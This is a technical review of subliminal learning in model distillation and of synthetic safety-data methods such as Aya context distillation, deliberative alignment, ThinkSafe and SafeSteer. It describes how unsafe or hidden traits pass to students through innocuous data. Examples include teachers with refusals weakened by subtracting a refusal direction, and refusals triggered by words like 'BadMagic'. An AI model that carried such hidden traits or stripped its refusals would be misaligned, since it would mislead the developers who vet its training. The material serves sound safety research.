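A short derivation explains why a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher can pick up an unrelated trait. Let $\theta_0$ be those starting weights, and let $f(\theta)$ be the outputs of a model with weights $\theta$ on the number prompts. Acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small step $d$, to $\theta_0 + d$. Let $J$ be the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. Because $d$ is small, the teacher's outputs change by about $Jd$.

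The student is still at $\theta_0$ and trains to match the teacher's outputs. Under squared error, its loss is

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(\theta) - f(\theta_0 + d)\rVert^2$$

At $\theta_0$, the gradient of this loss is about $-J^\top J d$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore moves the student by

$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J d$$

To see whether this is towards the teacher, take the inner product of the two steps. It is positive if they point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in opposite ones:

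$$d^\top \Delta = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\, \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. It points at least partly along $d$ unless $Jd$ is zero, which would mean that acquiring the trait didn't change the teacher's numbers at all. This holds even if the prompts have nothing to do with owls. Suppose the teacher learned to love owls through one step of gradient descent on a loss that is lower the more the model prefers owls. Then $d$ is the direction that lowers that loss fastest, and a small step partly along $d$ lowers it too.

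In an invented model with two weights, the numerical output is the sum of the weights, and the love of owls depends only on the first. The teacher raises the first weight by 0.1, so its output rises by 0.1. The student is trained only on that output, which doesn't show which weight changed. With a learning rate of 0.5, training raises both of the student's weights by 0.05. Its output now matches the teacher's exactly, and it has picked up half of the teacher's love of owls.

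If the trait instead depends on the first weight minus the second, a teacher trained on it raises the first weight and lowers the second by the same amount. The sum doesn't change, so the student learns nothing.

### Limits of the derivation

The derivation gives the direction of the student's first step but not how far the student moves. The inner product could be tiny, and a student could move slightly towards its teacher without naming an owl. The result also holds only near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that practical distillation takes many steps and that $J$ changes during training. A teacher that has moved further from the starting point gives its student a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change.

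Squared error on complete outputs is also a simplification, because a student often sees only text sampled from the teacher. The argument still holds on average over many samples, but each sample is mostly noise, so training on text should need far more data than training on the teacher's probabilities.

The result does not cover a student with different starting weights. Such a student has its own derivative, $K$, and the part of its first step that comes from the teacher's trait is $\eta K^\top J d$. This vector can point in any direction, so the student may move towards the trait, away from it or neither. If the two models have different numbers of weights, one can't compare their steps. Most of the student's first step would in any case come from the many other differences between the two models.

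The mathematics also does not match most of the experiments, in which the teacher gets its trait from a system prompt and its weights do not change. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a way to connect the two in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, similar to the refusal direction. Removing that vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. The students learned a vector that pointed in a similar direction, and undoing the students' change along that direction removed more than half of the new behaviour.

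Adding the vector for loving owls to a model also changes which numbers it predicts, and the change differs from model to model. When Blank and colleagues added a trait's vector to OLMo, an open model from another developer, OLMo became worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with the same trait had written. Learning to love owls would therefore not help an OLMo student predict those numbers.

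A single vector may not explain everything that students pick up. On letter counting, Dubiński and colleagues got 48.8% accuracy with the best vector they found, but a student reached 59.8% when they trained only the attention layers of both teacher and student.

### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Researchers have disagreed about whether subliminal learning is a general property of distillation or a quirk of LoRA, the add-on method that Guo and colleagues compared with full fine-tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds the product of two thin matrices to an unchanged weight matrix $W_0$:

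$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank. A matrix with 3,584 rows and columns has about 12.8 million entries, but at rank 8 the developer trains only 57,344 numbers. The change to each matrix can then use only eight independent directions.

Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak at very low LoRA ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and fell at higher ranks. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, so they concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. If they were right, developers could avoid subliminal learning by training all the weights.

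*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) traced the peak to the learning rate. Nief's team had used the same learning rate at every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng's team tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer of the trait fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

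Full fine-tuning also passed on the trait strongly when the student trained on 500,000 different sequences. Repeating a small dataset was less effective than using more distinct sequences. After 40 passes over 10,000 sequences, the higher-rank students had a weaker preference for cats than students trained for two passes over 25,800.

Feng and colleagues suggest that students with few examples and many trainable weights can memorise the number sequences. Limiting the weights or adding examples makes memorising harder, and imitating whatever produced the numbers becomes the simpler solution. This account is plausible, but they tested it mainly on simple preferences. They also picked the learning rate at which each student showed the trait most, so their figures are closer to the effect's maximum strength than to what a developer would normally see.

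The claim that subliminal learning occurs only under LoRA is therefore wrong, but Nief's team also found that it is fragile, and that result still stands. Some of their wolf students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which names the model and its maker. When the researchers removed that prompt at test time, the rate for the best of these students fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. A developer who changes the system prompt after training could lose most of an inherited trait without knowing it was there.

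### Larger datasets make the trait more specific

Dong's team also found that students pick up the teacher's specific preference more reliably as the dataset grows. They trained students on numbers from teachers that each favoured one of 16 animals, then compared each student's preference for its teacher's animal with its preference for the others. With 1,000 sequences, the teacher's animal stood out from all the alternatives in only 2 of the 16 cases. With 40,000, it did so in 14. Students trained on less data often drifted towards a better-known relative of the teacher's animal, so a teacher that favoured tigers could produce a student that favoured lions.

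To check that this came from having more distinct examples and not just more training, the researchers kept the total at 60,000 rows and varied how many were distinct. The effect still grew with the number of distinct rows. A developer who tests a small sample of a teacher's data before buying the rest could therefore see a vague or harmless preference and miss what a student would learn from the full dataset.

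A student can learn a subject from its teacher without learning the teacher's attitude to it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and from teachers that hated them. Asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-lovers named the cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-haters in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students of a crimson-loving teacher called their favourite 65% of the time and students of a crimson-hating one only 3%. Safety behaviour is an attitude to certain subjects, so a student that picked up its teacher's interest in weapons but not its disapproval of them would not have learned the safety behaviour.

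Even a strong subliminal effect on behaviour may leave refusals mostly unchanged. In the evil-teacher experiment, Dong and colleagues also measured how likely the students were to open their answers to harmful requests with words such as "Sorry". This likelihood hardly changed, although by then a third of the students' answers to the other questions were unsafe. The researchers didn't score complete answers to the harmful requests, so some students may have apologised and then helped.

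### Measuring how much weakened refusal passes on

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested refusals more directly. They made two safety-trained models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refuse less by subtracting the refusal direction from their activations at several strengths. Each modified teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They used LoRA to train a fresh copy of the same model on each teacher's answers, then sent that copy 100 harmful requests.

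They defined the transfer ratio as the student's rise in harmful answers divided by the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student of weakened teacher} - \text{student of normal teacher}}{\text{weakened teacher} - \text{normal teacher}}$$

A ratio of 0 means none of the weakening was passed on, and 1 means all of it was. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model answered.

| Strength of weakening | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama ratio | Qwen ratio |
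|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Llama students kept nearly all their refusals until the teacher had lost almost all of its own, while Qwen students lost some even when the teacher's refusals were only moderately weakened. Guo and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can also erode refusals, but it can't explain much of the loss here. Students of normal teachers were trained the same way on the same prompts, and they answered only 2% and 6% of the harmful requests.

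It is less certain that the transfer was subliminal. The teachers wrote ordinary prose, and the researchers discarded answers only if they were repetitive or failed to generate. A teacher that has lost its refusals may also give fewer warnings or agree more eagerly, and a student could learn that from the text. At the highest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs in the safety test were degenerate, so damaged text may have contributed too. König and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try subtracting random directions, which would show whether any disturbance of the teacher has a similar effect. They also trained only one student for each cell of the table.

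These students started with safety training and lost part of it, so the experiment doesn't show that a base model could gain refusals in the same way.

### Broad traits and triggered refusals

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues compared two kinds of hidden trait in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (October 2026). Some teacher models had trained on benchmark questions from either GPQA (graduate-level science) or ARC-Challenge (school science). Others had learned to refuse any request containing a trigger, such as the word "BadMagic" or the number 86465, and to answer normally otherwise. All the teachers then wrote number sequences and answered general questions from the Dolly dataset. This data contained no benchmark questions or triggered refusals.

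The researchers trained some students on the teachers' text and others on the teachers' probabilities for each token. The table shows results averaged over four students from the Qwen and Gemma families. The refusal results are also averaged over four triggers.

| Trait | Before training | Text: numbers | Text: Dolly | Probabilities: numbers | Probabilities: Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA score | 26.3% | 29.4% | 31.1% | 28.2% | 31.1% |
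| ARC-Challenge score | 72.7% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| Refusals when triggered | 2.2% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 31.0% |

The teachers refused nearly every triggered request, but students trained on their text refused no more often than before. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities often did refuse, in one case 85.5% of the time. The trigger in that case consisted of the common words "name", "difference" and "many", which the researchers chose because they were frequent in the training data. A teacher's probability of refusing may rise slightly whenever one of those words appears. That rise is visible in the probabilities but almost never in a single sampled answer.

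The evidence that benchmark knowledge passed through text is uneven. GPQA questions have four options, so the students started close to the 25% expected from guessing. The average gain from number sequences was three percentage points, or about six of the test's 198 questions. In a control with the smallest Qwen model, numbers from a teacher that had never trained on GPQA produced more than half of the gain.

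The ARC-Challenge results are better evidence. The same small Qwen model scored 50.0% before training, 47.4% after training on an ordinary teacher's numbers and 56.3% after training on the benchmark teacher's numbers. It may have improved at handling multiple-choice questions without learning any science, but something useful did pass through the numbers, even though the student was smaller than its teacher and had different weights. The Gemma students hardly improved on this test.

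Mansurov and colleagues conclude that broad traits can pass to a student through training on text, while traits that appear only under a particular condition mostly don't. A broad trait changes the teacher's output at many points, but a triggered trait leaves it almost unchanged when the trigger is absent, so the student has little to learn from. For such a trait, $Jd$ in the derivation is close to zero on harmless prompts.

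That result doesn't show that the effect is exactly zero, and the refusal students trained on only 3,000 examples each. Dubiński's team trained a Qwen teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then had it write number sequences. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name, and never on prompts with a male name or no name. A student trained on the text of the sequences also picked up the trait, but its training used 4.5 million sequences. It first answered a female-name prompt in French after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate of French answers to such prompts peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

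A conditional trait can therefore pass through unrelated text, but it needs far more data than a simple preference does. Most of Mansurov's results come from a single training run. Mansurov's refusal students were also fully fine-tuned, and in Feng's experiments full fine-tuning passed on very little until the dataset was large.

Ordinary safety behaviour is also a conditional trait, since a well-behaved teacher refuses harmful requests and answers everything else. This would explain why the students' refusals didn't reliably match the teacher's in Tang and Yen's experiment, although their attitude to risk did. It may also explain why König's result looks different. König's team weakened their teachers on every prompt, including harmless ones, so the change was broad.

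### What the 2023 students could have inherited this way

OpenAI and Meta trained their base models separately, so neither ChatGPT nor text-davinci-003, which wrote Alpaca's data, shared starting weights with LLaMA. The derivation therefore does not apply to Alpaca, Vicuna or WizardLM, and the letter-counting experiment suggests that a model-specific signal would have had little or no effect on them.

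Visible text is enough to explain the student models' refusals. The ShareGPT data contained at least hundreds of refusals in ChatGPT's wording, and any base model can learn from those, whatever its weights. Removing visible refusals from the Tulu 2 mixture nearly tripled the student's harmful answers, which would be surprising if the hundreds of thousands of remaining answers had been passing on the same caution invisibly. DeepSeek's Llama and Qwen students inherited almost none of R1's censorship from answers that did not show it, but a Qwen model learned it from a few dozen visible examples.

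Hidden transfer of opinions is harder to rule out, because some traits can pass between model families through ordinary prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed on a liking for Catholicism, New York City or Stalin. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that such transfer is possible when the requests cover a broad range of subjects, as they did in the 2023 datasets.

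Feng and colleagues describe a version of this experiment in which the teacher answered Alpaca's instructions while favouring the United Kingdom, and the researchers deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the country. Later work found that people and language models could often still detect the preference in the remaining answers. A student with different weights could presumably learn from those traces as well. ChatGPT's political leanings could have reached its students in a similar way, through small choices of example and emphasis that a search for stock phrases would not catch. However, the teachers in these experiments were told to favour something, and ChatGPT's ordinary leanings were probably weaker.

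Number sequences leave much less room for such traces, but Dong's team also reports some transfer between model families from tightly restricted data. They told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed every model name from what it wrote. A Gemma student trained on 100,000 of its examples then ranked GPT first in a list of possible identities. The effects on animal and plant preferences were weaker and noisier than within one family. Some traits can therefore pass between models with different starting weights, but no experiment has yet transferred refusals between such models without showing the student examples of refusals.

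## Teaching safety on purpose with synthetic data

A developer who wants a student model to refuse harmful requests can have a model write safety examples and train the student on them. The developer then decides which requests get refusals and what reasons the answers give, instead of hoping the student picks up the teacher's caution from its other answers. Nobody made these decisions for the student models of 2023.

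### Safety context distillation in the Aya model

*Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 13-billion-parameter model that follows instructions in 101 languages. Without safety training, it gave harmful answers to about 90% of the harmful requests in the researchers' test. When they put a safety instruction in front of each request, it refused 88% on average. The instruction told the model that if the request was harmful, unethical or illegal, it should explain that it doesn't engage in such requests.

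The refusals often named Cohere, the company behind the project, as the model's maker. Another Cohere model, Command, had written some of Aya's training answers, so the researchers assumed that Aya had learned from Command to refuse. Like Vicuna, Aya seems to have inherited refusals that nobody meant to teach it, but it rarely used them without the instruction.

Earlier work had found that leaving the instruction in place permanently makes models refuse harmless requests too. In Aya, an instruction that listed toxic and harmful content also made toxic completions about 19% more likely when the model completed open-ended sentences about racial and gender groups.

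Safety context distillation trains the effect of the instruction into the model, so that users don't need the instruction itself. For Aya, it worked like this:

1. The researchers collected 1,360 harmful prompts per language, using machine translation for languages that the original collections didn't cover.
2. They put the safety instruction in front of each prompt and had an early version of Aya write one answer.
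3. They removed the instruction and paired each answer with the bare prompt.
4. They added these pairs to Aya's ordinary fine-tuning data, with a weight of 3%, and trained the model on the mixture.

Let $s$ be the instruction, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the answer. The teacher writes $y$ with probability $\pi_T(y \mid s, x)$, but the student's loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, without the $s$. On the training prompts, the average loss is lowest when

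$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_T(y \mid s, x)$$

The student then answers like the instructed teacher, even without the instruction. The other 97% of the mixture contains ordinary requests and answers, which should keep the student from refusing everything.

Human raters found that harmful answers in English, Arabic and Hindi fell from 89–90% to 4–11%. Across the languages tested, the student gave harmful answers 5% of the time on average, compared with 12% for its teacher with the instruction. A student can therefore be safer than the model that wrote its safety data, perhaps because training makes it give the teacher's usual response more consistently.

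The student lost between 0.2 and 3.2 points on each of eight capability scores. The researchers also read its answers to ordinary prompts in English and Turkish and found one arguable false refusal, of a request for harmless financial advice. Those prompts weren't chosen to sound harmful, so the researchers could easily have missed the kind of false refusal that Bianchi and colleagues found.

The harmful test prompts came from a benchmark that also supplied training prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how the student handles unfamiliar requests. Two other findings suggest that the student learned to decline a type of request rather than to avoid harmful text in general. The annotators called many refusals apologetic, repetitive and unspecific. And when the model continued harmless sentences, its chance of writing something toxic at least once in 25 attempts stayed at 8%.

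### Deliberative alignment

Aya's student was trained on the answers the instruction produced, but not on how to get from the instruction to an answer. Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, adds this reasoning to the training data. A reasoning model receives the request together with a written safety policy, and writes out how the policy applies before it answers. The developer then removes the policy and trains the student to reproduce both the reasoning $c$ and the answer $y$, using the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(c, y \mid x)$.

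Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested how well this works when the teacher and student are different models. Their policies were more detailed than Aya's one-line instruction. The policy on crime, for example, lets a model explain how famous hackers operated but not how to repeat what they did. The teacher had to quote the relevant parts of the policy and decide whether to refuse, answer in a safer form or comply. A separate safety classifier then filtered out harmful answers.

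The experiments used seven teachers and six students. Six of the teachers were themselves students of DeepSeek-R1, and the seventh was QwQ-32B. Larger teachers generally gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts, but their students were not safer than those of smaller teachers. The table shows results for one student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after training on each teacher's data. The harmful-answer rate is the unweighted average across three test sets.

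| Teacher | Harmful answers | School maths | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 31.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 17.3% | 24.0% | 32.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 23.0% | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 22.5% | 43.1% | 25.4% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 21.7% | 73.0% | 49.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 30.6% | 76.7% | 53.1% |
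| R1-distilled Llama, 70B | 27.4% | 67.7% | 46.4% |
| QwQ, 32B | 37.3% | 36.3% | 38.9% |

The smallest teacher produced the safest student, while QwQ-32B made its student more harmful than it was before training. The smallest teacher's student may seem safe partly because it is incompetent. It solves only a quarter of school maths problems, so any harmful instructions it writes may also be too poor for a classifier to count. The low scores may also be misleading because the researchers cut off every answer at 2,048 tokens, and a student that reasons at length may never have reached its conclusion.

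Incompetence can't explain all the differences between teachers. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama as its teacher, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student gave harmful answers to only 4–13% of requests on the three tests and still solved 77% of the maths problems. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, it solved 87% but gave harmful answers to 17–21% of requests. For a much smaller student, Llama 3.2 1B, the rate of harmful answers on the jailbreak test WildJailbreak rose from 18.7% to 47.3% with the largest teacher but fell to 11.0% with the 8-billion-parameter one. The match between teacher and student seems to matter more than the teacher's size, though the study doesn't explain what makes a good match.

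The students' judgement was also unreliable. Pathmanathan and Huang had each student answer every harmful request eight times, and found that many requests that drew a harmful answer on the first attempt drew a safe one more than half the time. The harmful answers looked more like the student's old behaviour. When the student wrote them, its internal activations stayed closer to those of the model before training.

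The researchers used this to pick the one of eight answers whose activations least resembled the original model's. This cut harmful answers by an average of roughly 30% in relative terms, but also lowered maths and knowledge scores by about 8% and 11%. Apparently, a student that has learned to reason about a policy can still fall back on its earlier behaviour.

The three test sets didn't overlap with the training prompts, and many of their requests used jailbreaks, so this was a better test of unfamiliar wording than Aya's. But the study reports no test of false refusals. Some of the students may have become safer by refusing more of everything, and choosing the answer least like the old model could make that worse. The researchers also didn't change the policy to see if a student's decisions changed with it, which would directly test whether students learn the policy or just a general caution.

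### Explanations in Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document about how they should behave. The previous version listed separate principles. The new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

Anthropic argues that training a model to follow a narrow rule can have bad effects on how it behaves in other situations. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when people discuss emotional topics. If training enforces that rule even when it doesn't serve the user, the model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

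Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of synthetic training data. Some of this data helps future models learn the constitution, and some consists of conversations in which it is relevant, with suitable answers. Claude also ranks possible answers. Existing models therefore write some of their successors' training data. Unlike the student models of 2023, these successors are also given the reasons for the answers.

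The announcement gives no measurements, so it can't show that explanations work better than rules. *Refuse without Refusal* gives the idea some support, but the explanations in that experiment were only a few sentences long, so its results may not apply to a document that covers a model's whole character.

### Safety data that the student writes itself

Aya's teacher was an early version of Aya, while the deliberative alignment students learned from other models. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *THINKSAFE* that a student should write its own safety data. Before each harmful prompt, their method, ThinkSafe, adds a sentence saying that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. The student writes its reasoning and an answer, and also answers harmless prompts without the extra sentence. A safety classifier removes unsafe answers, and the student trains on the rest without the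 added sentence.

The argument for self-written data starts from how far training has to move the student. Let $p$ be the student's distribution of answers to a prompt before safety training, and $\alpha$ the probability that one of its answers passes the safety filter. Let $p^+$ be its distribution over the answers that pass, which is $p/\alpha$ for each of them. For any writer $r$ whose answers all pass the filter,

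$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\Vert\, p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\Vert\, p^+)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. The first term on the right is the minimum divergence needed to answer safely, whoever writes the data. The second is the additional divergence from imitating the writer's way of answering safely, and it is zero only if the writer produces the various safe answers in the same proportions as the student does.

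As an invented example, suppose a student helps with a harmful request 90% of the time, gives a short refusal 8% of the time and gives a long one 2% of the time. Its probability of refusing, $\alpha$, is 0.1, so a teacher that always refuses has a KL divergence from the student of at least $-\ln \alpha \approx 2.3$ nats. A teacher that always writes the long refusal adds another 1.6 nats, although the long refusal is no safer than the short one.

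This argument only partly supports ThinkSafe. Telling the student to refuse changes the mixture of refusals it writes, so its data also has some extra divergence. Lee and colleagues prove an advantage over a teacher only if that extra divergence is small enough. They also acknowledge that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee better reasoning, which has to be tested in experiments.

The table shows results for two 8-billion-parameter models. Each cell lists, in order, harmful answers on HarmBench, refusals of harmless requests on XSTest, and average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests.

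| Safety data | Qwen3-8B | R1-distilled Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% / 0.4% / 76.1% | 52.3% / 0.4% / 67.7% |
| Short fixed reasoning, then a refusal | 24.4% / 37.6% / 78.0% | 32.4% / 50.0% / 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1's answers (SafeChain) | 41.2% / 1.2% / 78.7% | 44.5% / 1.6% / 64.1% |
| A larger model's reasoning about a policy (STAR-1) | 24.4% / 6.8% / 78.6% | 21.3% / 12.0% / 64.5% |
| The student's own answers (ThinkSafe) | 9.1% / 1.2% / 78.4% | 27.1% / 1.6% / 67.6% |

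Safety data written by another model lowered the Llama model's reasoning score by three to four points, while data it wrote itself hardly lowered the score at all. Every kind of safety data raised Qwen3-8B's reasoning score, so a teacher's data doesn't always harm reasoning. The Llama result also doesn't fit well with the theory that unfamiliar data causes the loss. That model had already been trained as a student of R1, so R1's answers should have been unusually familiar to it, but they still lowered its score.

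The clearest sign of harm came when Lee and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on safety data written by another, R1's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student. Qwen3's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points, from about 65% to about 42%. This left it below the model that wrote the data, which scored 54%.

Most of the gain in safety comes from the instruction to refuse, rather than from having the model write its own training data. Training Qwen3-8B on its own filtered answers made it no safer when those answers were written without the instruction. Its rate of bad outcomes, averaged over three harmful-request tests and XSTest, was 21.3%, compared with 19.6% before training and 4.5% with the instruction. SafeChain's data came from R1 without such an instruction, so its poor safety results may have little to do with which model wrote the data.

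Including reasons in the refusals seems to help here too, though not for every model. Removing the reasoning raised the Llama model's rate of bad outcomes from 19.1% to 33.7% and lowered its reasoning score by about three points. In the smallest Qwen model, the same change slightly improved safety.

ThinkSafe's false-refusal results are among the more useful in this area, because XSTest uses harmless requests that sound harmful. The harmful-answer rates are less reliable, because the same classifier filtered the training data and judged the results, and the students may partly have learned what it accepts. The method also needs a student that can already recognise harm and refuse when told to, which may rule out base models.

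### Correcting the student's own answers

Aya and ThinkSafe build a fixed set of answers before training. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) has the student write answers during training and corrects its probabilities as it goes. The teacher is a copy of the student with the refusal direction added to its activations at every position, which makes it refuse nearly everything. When asked who Larry Page was, the Llama 3.2 teacher declined on the grounds that it couldn't give guidance on hacking or fraud.

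To limit the damage, the researchers looked for the 50 tokens in the vocabulary whose probability the refusal direction most consistently raised. The student then answered 100 harmful prompts. At each position in its answers, training reduced

$$\sum_{v \in S} p_s(v) \log \frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

where $S$ is the set of 50 tokens and $p_s(v)$ and $p_t(v)$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token $v$. In ordinary distillation of this kind, the sum covers the whole vocabulary, so the student also copies whatever else the teacher's altered activations do to its writing. Restricting the sum to 50 tokens mostly preserved maths and programming. In Llama 3.2 3B, the average score on those two skills was 44.9% with the restriction and 41.1% without it.

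The table below shows the results for the four models. Harmful answers are averaged over seven tests and capability over five. The last two columns show refusals of 805 ordinary harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful answers: before / after | Capability: before / after | Harmless refused: before / after | Harmless refused by teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% / 0.9% | 71.7 / 71.4 | 2.2% / 4.0% | 98.4% |
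| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% / 1.5% | 68.9 / 69.2 | 1.4% / 2.7% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% / 4.1% | 63.6 / 62.9 | 2.1% / 2.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% / 3.5% | 63.6 / 63.2 | 1.6% / 1.2% | 100% |

The students didn't inherit their teachers' habit of refusing everything. Safety improved in the Qwen models but only slightly in Llama, and all four models were already fairly safe. Refusals of harmless requests roughly doubled in the Qwen models but remained rare. Li and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that sound harmful, which a student with this training would be most likely to refuse by mistake.

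In SafeSteer, a teacher with no judgement produced a student that refuses selectively. The training loss covered only harmful prompts, and the student could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the teacher strengthened the student's response to requests it already recognised as harmful. This supports the idea that safety data can work by using judgement the student already has. It also means that SafeSteer can't show whether judgement passes from a teacher to a student.

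The method also depends on choosing the tokens well. When the researchers chose them from the normal Llama 3 8B's answers instead of the teacher's refusals, the set filled up with formatting such as paragraph breaks. After the model was trained on that set, its rate of harmful answers on one test rose from 1% to 75%.

### Refusals in the pretraining corpus

ThinkSafe and SafeSteer both start with a model that can already refuse. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to build that ability into the base model. The refusals they added to the pretraining data came with the request and the reason for refusing, unlike those that reach the web by accident.

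They scored web pages from the FineWeb corpus from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A language model rewrote the moderately harmful pages to add context and warnings. For example, it turned the caption of a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The model turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something dangerous and the other politely declines, explains why and, where appropriate, suggests an alternative. Many of these dialogues replace "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations, so the lesson isn't tied to chatbots. The model then turned the dialogues into articles that teach the same moral points.

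The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this text. They fine-tuned each model on chat data with safety examples, then on school maths problems to see whether it would still refuse harmful requests. The table shows how often the models answered such requests after the maths training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful answers after maths training |
|---|---|
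| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral articles | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text without adding anything made the final model slightly worse, perhaps because it hadn't been trained on the subjects it was supposed to refuse. Adding refusals helped, and so did adding articles that contain no refusals in dialogue form. The improvement from the articles is some evidence that a model can use reasons it learned in one format to make decisions in another. But both additions also included more text about harm, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the moral reasoning from the effect of the extra text.

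A special marker in the harmful passages reduced the rate further, to about 8%. The developers used it to steer the model away from text likely to produce the marker. When they introduced the marker only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%, so early exposure to the marker mattered.

Before the maths training, all the models looked almost equally safe, with harmful answers close to zero, so a developer who tested them at that stage would have seen no benefit from the new pretraining text. This is one of the few studies to measure whether the effects of written safety data last, although it tested only one small model size and one kind of later training.

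The models trained on the new text did about as well as the standard model on nine common capability tests. The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from it, but its results section reports no such loss on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

### Safety training in languages outside the data

Most of these studies test students on new requests, but the kinds of harm are usually familiar. Pathmanathan and Huang's training prompts cover eight categories, from harassment to copyright, and their test requests mostly fall within the same range. SafeSteer's students did well on six benchmarks besides the one that supplied their training prompts, but those benchmarks also cover well-known harms. None of these studies left a whole category, such as self-harm, out of the training data and then tested students on it.

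Languages are easier to leave out of safety data. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested it in ten languages. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers on the MultiJail test before and after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a baseline for their own method.

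| Language | In the training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 12.7% | 3.8% |
| Bengali | Yes | 22.2% | 8.9% |
| Italian | No | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Vietnamese | No | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| Korean | No | 13.3% | 5.7% |
| Thai | No | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| Javanese | No | 19.7% | 35.9% |
| Swahili | No | 94.9% | 96.2% |

The improvement in Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai can't come directly from shared refusal phrases or alarming words. The student must have connected requests by meaning, as the judgement hypothesis predicts. But it may have relied on links it formed between languages in pretraining, and its earlier safety training already worked fairly well in those four languages.

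The training had no effect in Swahili, where the model already had almost no safeguards. In Javanese, the model did worse on this test but slightly better on another, where the rate fell from 18.0% to 16.6%, so the worse result may not be general.

Qin and colleagues try to close the gap with a version of context distillation in which the extra context is a translation. The teacher and student are the same model, and both receive a harmful request in, for example, Bengali. The teacher also gets the English version and an instruction to reason in English before it answers in Bengali. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, with more weight on tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. No one has to supply a safe answer in any language. The researchers report that the method beat the existing methods they compared it with, carried over to languages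 not used in training, and preserved general ability.
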